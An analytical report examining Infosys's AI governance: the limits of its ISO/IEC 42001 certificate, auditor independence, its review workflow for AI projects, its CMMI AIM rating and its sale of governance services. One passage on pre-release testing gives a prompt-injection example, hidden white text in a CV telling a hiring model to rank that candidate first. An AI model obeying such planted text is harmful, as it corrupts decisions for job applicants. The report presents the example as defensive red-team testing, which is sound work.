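Certification gives Infosys no presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act. Companies often write that their systems "align" with the law, as HCLTech does in its announcement, but alignment has no legal effect. If Infosys sold a tool for ranking job applicants in Europe under its own name, it would still have to show that the tool met the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Records from its management system could help, since the Act also requires risk management and documentation, but a regulator could find the tool unlawful while the certificate remained valid.

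The certificate also does not approve any product. Mphasis's certificate expressly gives no permission to label products or services, and NABCB (2025) forbids certified companies from using its symbol in a way that suggests approval of a product, process or service. Yet Mphasis's chief executive said the certification assures clients that "every Mphasis AI solution" meets the highest global standards. Clients may well read Infosys's announcement the same way, given Nayak's remark about ethical deployment.

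### Does certification change what companies do?

There is a reasonable case that the certification is useful. The auditors can read documents that Infosys keeps private, including its AI Policy, and can withhold the certificate if staff ignore them. The preparation may be as useful as the audit, because a company with thousands of projects has to find out where it uses AI and who is responsible for each system. The certificate also gives buyers a quick answer about a supplier's AI governance, which they would struggle to investigate themselves. Quadrasystems.net's co-founder called its own certificate "a due-diligence answer" for clients whose boards or regulators ask how their AI supplier is governed.

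The audit's weaknesses are mostly in what the company controls. The company proposes the scope, sets its own limits on acceptable risk, and chooses and pays the certification body, which may lose the client to a more lenient competitor if it is too strict. The audit also does not certify how any model behaves. Canada's accreditation authority encountered part of this problem in a pilot that combined audits of organisations with reviews of individual AI products. Sartoretto reports that the authority concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 is intentionally general and that higher-risk uses need additional sector schemes with testable criteria, as forestry and food safety already have.

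No published study appears to have measured whether companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have fewer AI failures or follow their procedures more closely than companies without them. The standard is only three years old, and there is no common record of AI failures for comparing companies. Research on older standards and audits gives some indication of whether certification has these effects.

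*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management systems, by comparing how well more than 3,000 American industrial facilities complied with air-pollution law. Certified facilities spent less time in violation, even after a statistical adjustment for the possibility that better-run facilities were more likely to seek certification. This is encouraging because ISO 14001, like ISO/IEC 42001, prescribes a management process, and it sets no emission limits. But those facilities faced government inspectors and legal limits on their emissions. Infosys's AI projects often have no comparable inspectors or legal limits, so its management system has to rely more on the company's own standards.

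*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment on how auditors are chosen and paid. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and 473 industrial plants that had to commission pollution audits. Under the normal system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of their readings. Auditors under the normal system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Those under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

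These plants had a stronger reason to want a false report than Infosys does, since a bad reading could bring legal penalties, while ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary. So the experiment is not evidence that TUV India was lenient. But like the plants, Infosys chose and paid its auditor, and a misjudged impact assessment is harder to recheck than a chimney reading. Accreditation provides some rechecking, because the accreditor's assessors review a certifier's files and watch its auditors at work, but it doesn't change who pays the auditor.

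## How the framework is applied to AI projects

The fullest public account of how Infosys handles an individual AI use case is a short case study that IBM published in 2025. IBM has a reason to present the process favorably, since Infosys built its AI management system with IBM's governance software, watsonx.governance, and the two companies now sell the same model to other businesses.

### From proposal to monitoring

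According to IBM, the system handles internal uses of AI, client projects and tools from other suppliers. Staff work from prefilled compliance questionnaires, and the software assigns each use case a risk category. The AI Review Board (AIRB) gives approval early in development. Low-risk uses and tools on an approved list are processed faster, with less manual work. Dashboards and alerts then track the models' behavior.

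IBM writes that the risk categories follow both ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 defines no risk categories, so the categories IBM mentions are probably the four levels in Infosys's HAIP report.

In a hypothetical example of how these steps might fit together, a European bank hires Infosys to build a tool that uses another company's language model to rank job applicants.

The project team would register the tool and complete the questionnaire. Prefilled answers save time and keep routine facts consistent, but people in a hurry tend to leave default answers unchanged. IBM does not explain which answers the software supplies or who checks them.

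The software should then classify the tool as high-risk, as the AI Act does. But the result depends on what the team entered. If the team described the tool as a document-sorting assistant for the personnel department, the software might put it in a lower category and send it down the fast route. Reviewing a sample of the low-risk entries would catch some of these mistakes, but neither IBM nor Infosys mentions such a check. It is also unclear whether the Board sees any fast-route cases.

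The allowlist has a similar weakness because it is a list of approved tools, while the risk often depends on how a tool is used. A recruiter could paste fifty CVs into an approved chatbot and ask it to rank them, which would turn a general office tool into a hiring system. Infosys may approve each tool only for certain purposes, but IBM's description does not cover this.

If the software classified the bank's tool correctly, the project would go to the AI Review Board. Infosys does not appear to have published who sits on the Board, what criteria it applies or whether it can stop a project that a business unit wants. Early approval makes sense because changing a design costs less than changing finished software. At that stage, however, the Board can only judge a plan and cannot know how often the tool will rank women below equally qualified men. IBM does not mention a second review after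 testing.

The tool would also need the impact and risk assessment that Infosys requires for every AI use case. In its HAIP report, Infosys wrote that it logs risks in a register, prioritizes them and addresses them through design changes and governance reviews. Before release, testers attack the system by hand and with automated tools (red-teaming). For the bank's tool, a tester might submit two CVs that differ only in the year of graduation and compare their ranks. The tester might also hide white text in a CV that tells the model to rank that candidate first. Infosys has not published how well a system must do in such tests before it can go live.

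Once the tool was in use, Infosys would check it for bias and for "drift", a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions become less like those in the model's training data. For example, if the bank started hiring for different skills, a model trained on its earlier hires could rank the wrong applicants first. The dashboards could show this, but the public accounts leave out what triggers an alert, who must respond and who can switch the tool off.

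### What Infosys advises other developers to do

The Responsible AI Office has published a more detailed guide for outsiders, *Starter Pack for Responsible Innovation* (2026), which gives some idea of what the missing steps might look like. The guide is for developers in a British-Indian technology programme and is not Infosys's internal procedure.

Under the guide, developers should obtain any applicable sign-offs from the legal team, the data protection officer, the Responsible AI Office and the intellectual-property team before deployment, and keep the approvals on file. Retiring a system requires approval from its owner, its business sponsor and an "AI Governance Council".

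Developers also answer five questions on each of eight principles with "yes", "maybe" or "no". The weighted score helps determine whether a system is ready for deployment, needs further review or needs a redesign. Several of the questions would suit the bank's tool. One is whether people who might be affected had a say in the design or testing, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not require. Another is whether human reviewers can override the system.

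However, the project's own developers and stakeholders answer the questions, and they usually want the project to go ahead. The guide is also much more exact about accuracy than about fairness. It defines accuracy as the share of predictions that are correct. For fairness, its table of metrics lists only "There should not be any bias in data", with no formula or acceptable gap between groups. A team could answer "yes" on fairness because it had run a test, even if the test found a large difference between men and women.

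### The reported results

IBM reports that the system has governed more than 2,700 AI use cases, which is good evidence that Infosys applies its process widely. Dividing this figure by Infosys's count of more than 4,600 AI projects would not give the share of projects covered, because the project count is more recent and one project may contain several use cases.

Infosys does not report how many of the 2,700 projects the Board rejected, how many teams had to make changes, how many projects took the fast route, or how many later caused an incident. Rejections and required changes would show that the process affects what Infosys builds. If the Board approved every project unchanged, the projects might have been unusually good, or the review might have been a formality.

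IBM also reports a 150 per cent improvement in "operational efficiency", but gives no baseline, unit or period. If efficiency means the number of use cases that staff process per hour, they now handle two and a half times as many, and a review that once took ten hours takes four. The six hours saved may have come from copying less data between forms, or from reading the assessment less carefully. The third headline figure, "zero downtime", means that the governance software stayed available, which is useful but doesn't measure the quality of the decisions.

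### What changes in client work

For client projects, Infosys makes many of its HAIP answers conditional on the contract or on "project requirements".

| Subject | What Infosys describes | What depends on the client or project |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Adversarial and stress tests in isolated, access-controlled environments | The conditions, extent and timing of tests |
| Technical documentation | For internal systems, an update every year or after a significant change | For client systems, when to update it and who may read it |
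| Evaluation results | Sharing with "relevant stakeholders" | Who receives them |
| Training data and privacy policies | Disclosure of data sources and privacy terms | Whether to disclose them, and to whom |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Notices and, for sensitive uses, consent options and access to a human | How to put this into practice |
| AI-generated content | Labels and watermarks, which Infosys "advocates" | How to put this into practice |

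There are good reasons for much of this. The bank owns its applicants' data, knows its own legal duties and would not want a supplier to publish its test results. Under the AI Act, the bank would probably count as the tool's provider, because it had the tool developed and would use it under its own name. The main legal duties would then fall on the bank, regardless of Infosys's internal policy.

But the arrangement weakens some of the safeguards that sound firmest, such as monitoring for bias. To check whether the tool treats older applicants fairly, Infosys would need to know the applicants' ages, how the tool ranked them and ideally how those hired performed. The bank holds all of this data, and could decline to share it or end Infosys's involvement at launch. The tool might then run for years without Infosys monitoring it.

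Infosys still decides whether to take the project, and it can require its own risk assessment, legal and privacy checks and Board approval before its staff build anything. It trains those staff, keeps the central incident record and can warn project teams about a newly discovered weakness. Infosys says it also reviews security measures at least once a year and during major updates.

Infosys also helps write its contracts with clients, so it could refuse to build a high-risk system unless the client agreed to bias monitoring and to telling the people affected. It may already do this in some contracts, but its HAIP report contains no such minimum terms. European law would require some of these terms for a hiring tool, but for a client in a country without such a law, the contract might be the applicants' only protection.

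### Two appraisals by the CMMI Institute's method

In 2026, Infosys also went through two appraisals under CMMI AI Maturity (AIM), a new model for rating how well organisations manage AI. The model comes from the CMMI Institute, a subsidiary of ISACA, the professional association for IT auditing and governance. CMMI stands for Capability Maturity Model Integration, a long-established way of rating companies' processes for developing software and delivering services. Level 5 is the highest rating, and Infosys first reached it in 1999 under CMMI's predecessor.

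An ISO/IEC 42001 audit determines whether a company is certified, whereas the CMMI Institute's AIM appraisal can place it on a scale. The two overlap enough that the institute has published a "crosswalk" matching its practices to the ISO standard. The institute's *CMMI AIM* (2026) describes the purpose of an appraisal as confirming both AI maturity and "performance outcomes", so an appraiser looks at business results as well as safeguards.

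Infosys (2026) announced the first appraisal, a pilot, on 11 June. It covered AI-assisted software development, maintenance, testing and support across the company's service lines and delivery centres. According to CMMI Institute's *Infosys Drives Global AI Innovation, Quality and Governance with CMMI AIM* (2026), Infosys chose eight practice areas for examination, including governance, data management, security, risk, and verification and validation. The pilot thus dealt largely with how Infosys's engineers use AI in their own work. A tool that ranks a bank's job applicants raises other questions, such as who can appeal against a rejection.

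On 25 November, Infosys (2026) announced that it was the first organisation to reach Level 5 under the AIM model. Benchmarked, a licensed partner of the CMMI Institute, carried out the appraisal. *Infosys first to reach CMMI AI maturity level 5* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the appraisal examined how Infosys governs, deploys and measures AI in its delivery work, and sampled more than 1,000 projects from different service lines, regions and independent functions.

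That is a large sample. An appraiser who checked 1,000 randomly chosen projects for missing impact assessments would almost certainly find the problem if it affected 1 per cent of projects, but would probably miss it with a sample of 20. However, the public account does not describe how Benchmarked chose the projects or how closely it examined each one. An examination could involve a few minutes of reading summary data or days of interviewing staff and checking records.

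The scope may also have left out Safety, the domain closest to responsible AI. The AIM model has eight domains, including Safety, which concerns the likelihood and severity of harm from AI, and Suppliers. A timeline in the institute's case study lists a Level 5 AIM appraisal of Infosys in 2026 covering only Development, Security and Data. CMMI Institute published the case study on 23 June, five months before Infosys announced its result, so the entry may refer to the pilot or to the November appraisal. If the November appraisal had the same scope, Infosys's Level 5 rating does not cover Safety or Suppliers, though the security and risk practices would still touch on both.

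### The gains Infosys reports

Infosys said the November appraisal confirmed "statistically validated gains". According to Lagonsin, these were higher productivity, faster releases, a shorter time to market, lower total cost of ownership and better business performance, but his report gives no figures for any of them.

In the earlier case study, CMMI Institute reports that Infosys beat its target for testing productivity by more than 22 per cent, using AI to write test cases, generate test data and automate repeat tests. For one healthcare client, the effort of building software fell by 15 to 20 per cent, the effort of analysing and sorting support requests fell by 20 to 25 per cent, and the time needed to resolve a request fell by half. The case study does not name the client. It also gives no comparison with similar work done without the AIM practices, so the savings may come from the AI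 tools rather than from better governance of them.

Infosys also beat its target for "defect escape", the rate at which testing misses bugs. This is the result most relevant to safety, but the case study gives no number for it. None of the published gains concerns bias, privacy or harm to the people clients use AI on.

### Helping to write the test

Infosys contributed to the AIM model before Benchmarked rated the company at Level 5. Dinesh Rao, its chief delivery officer, said Infosys had helped with "the content and assessment method".

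ISACA's *CMMI AIM will formally launch at Capability Creates Conference, 23-24 June 2026* explains that the institute involved companies in the pilot to confirm that appraisals work reliably and consistently across different industries. Ron Lear, the institute's vice president for CMMI strategy, said the participants' feedback had helped to make the model practical and robust. A model never tested at a company with more than 300,000 employees might well have proved unworkable at that size.

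A company that helps refine a test learns early what a good answer looks like, and it has little reason to propose questions it would fail. Infosys was one of only three companies appraised in the pilot, along with IBM Consulting and Government Technical Services Corporation.

Several firms had more than one role. CMMI Institute's *Acknowledgements* names IBM Consulting as the founding sponsor of the working group that wrote the AI content, and lists a director of Benchmarked and a KPMG partner among its members. Benchmarked also contributed to the pilot programme, and KPMG worked with Infosys on its pilot. However, the group had more than 25 members, none listed as an Infosys employee, and about 100 companies gave comments. Such connections are common when a model is new and few people know it well, and they are not evidence that Benchmarked was lenient. A repeat appraisal by a firm that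 had no part in developing the model would still make the rating more convincing.

Being first is also less significant because the institute launched the full model only in June 2026. Competitors had five months to prepare, and Infosys had already been through the pilot.

### Selling the framework

Infosys presents its own experience as a reason to buy its governance services. PAC, an IT research firm, writes that Infosys uses the Scan, Shield, Steer framework internally and bases its client offerings on the framework. One group of Scan products gives a client a single record of the compliance status of all its AI projects, much as the IBM-based system does for Infosys.

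Clients can also pay Infosys to review how their AI governance compares with recognised standards. A marketing story from Infosys BPM (2026), the group's business-process subsidiary, describes one such review, in which a team assesses a client's AI policies and strategy with help from the Responsible AI Office. This work gives the Office a commercial interest in describing Infosys's own governance as a success.

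In February 2025, Infosys released part of the framework as an open-source Responsible AI Toolkit, which addresses risks such as privacy breaches, bias, deepfakes and copyright violations, according to NDTV's *Infosys Unveils Open Source 'Responsible AI' Toolkit To Promote Ethical Use* (2025). IBM lists the toolkit as a component of Infosys's AI management system, so outsiders can inspect and test some of the system's code, but they cannot see how Infosys's project teams use the toolkit.

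Infosys's research arm has also produced evidence that other businesses need help. *As Agentic AI Gains Traction, 86% of Enterprises Anticipate Heightened Risks* (2025) announced a survey in which only 2 per cent of companies met all the standards in Infosys's responsible-AI benchmark, and another 15 per cent met three-quarters of them. The researchers surveyed 1,502 business executives anonymously online in Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and interviewed 40 senior executives.

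The survey is large, and anonymity may have made executives more willing to admit to problems. About 95 per cent of the senior executives reported an AI-related incident in the previous two years. But the 2 per cent figure depends on the threshold Infosys chose, and Infosys benefits from a high one because it sells governance services. Its announcement went further, stating that only 2 per cent of companies have "adequate" controls, which treats Infosys's own benchmark as the measure of adequacy.

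Infosys also reported that these leading companies had 39 per cent lower financial losses from AI incidents. If each respondent stood for one company, there were only about 30 leaders, so a few unusually large or small losses could shift the result considerably. The leaders may also differ from the rest in size, industry or how much they use AI. Infosys's recommendations included a central responsible-AI office with tools such as its own Scan, Shield, Steer. The survey covers other companies, and the announcement includes no score for Infosys itself.
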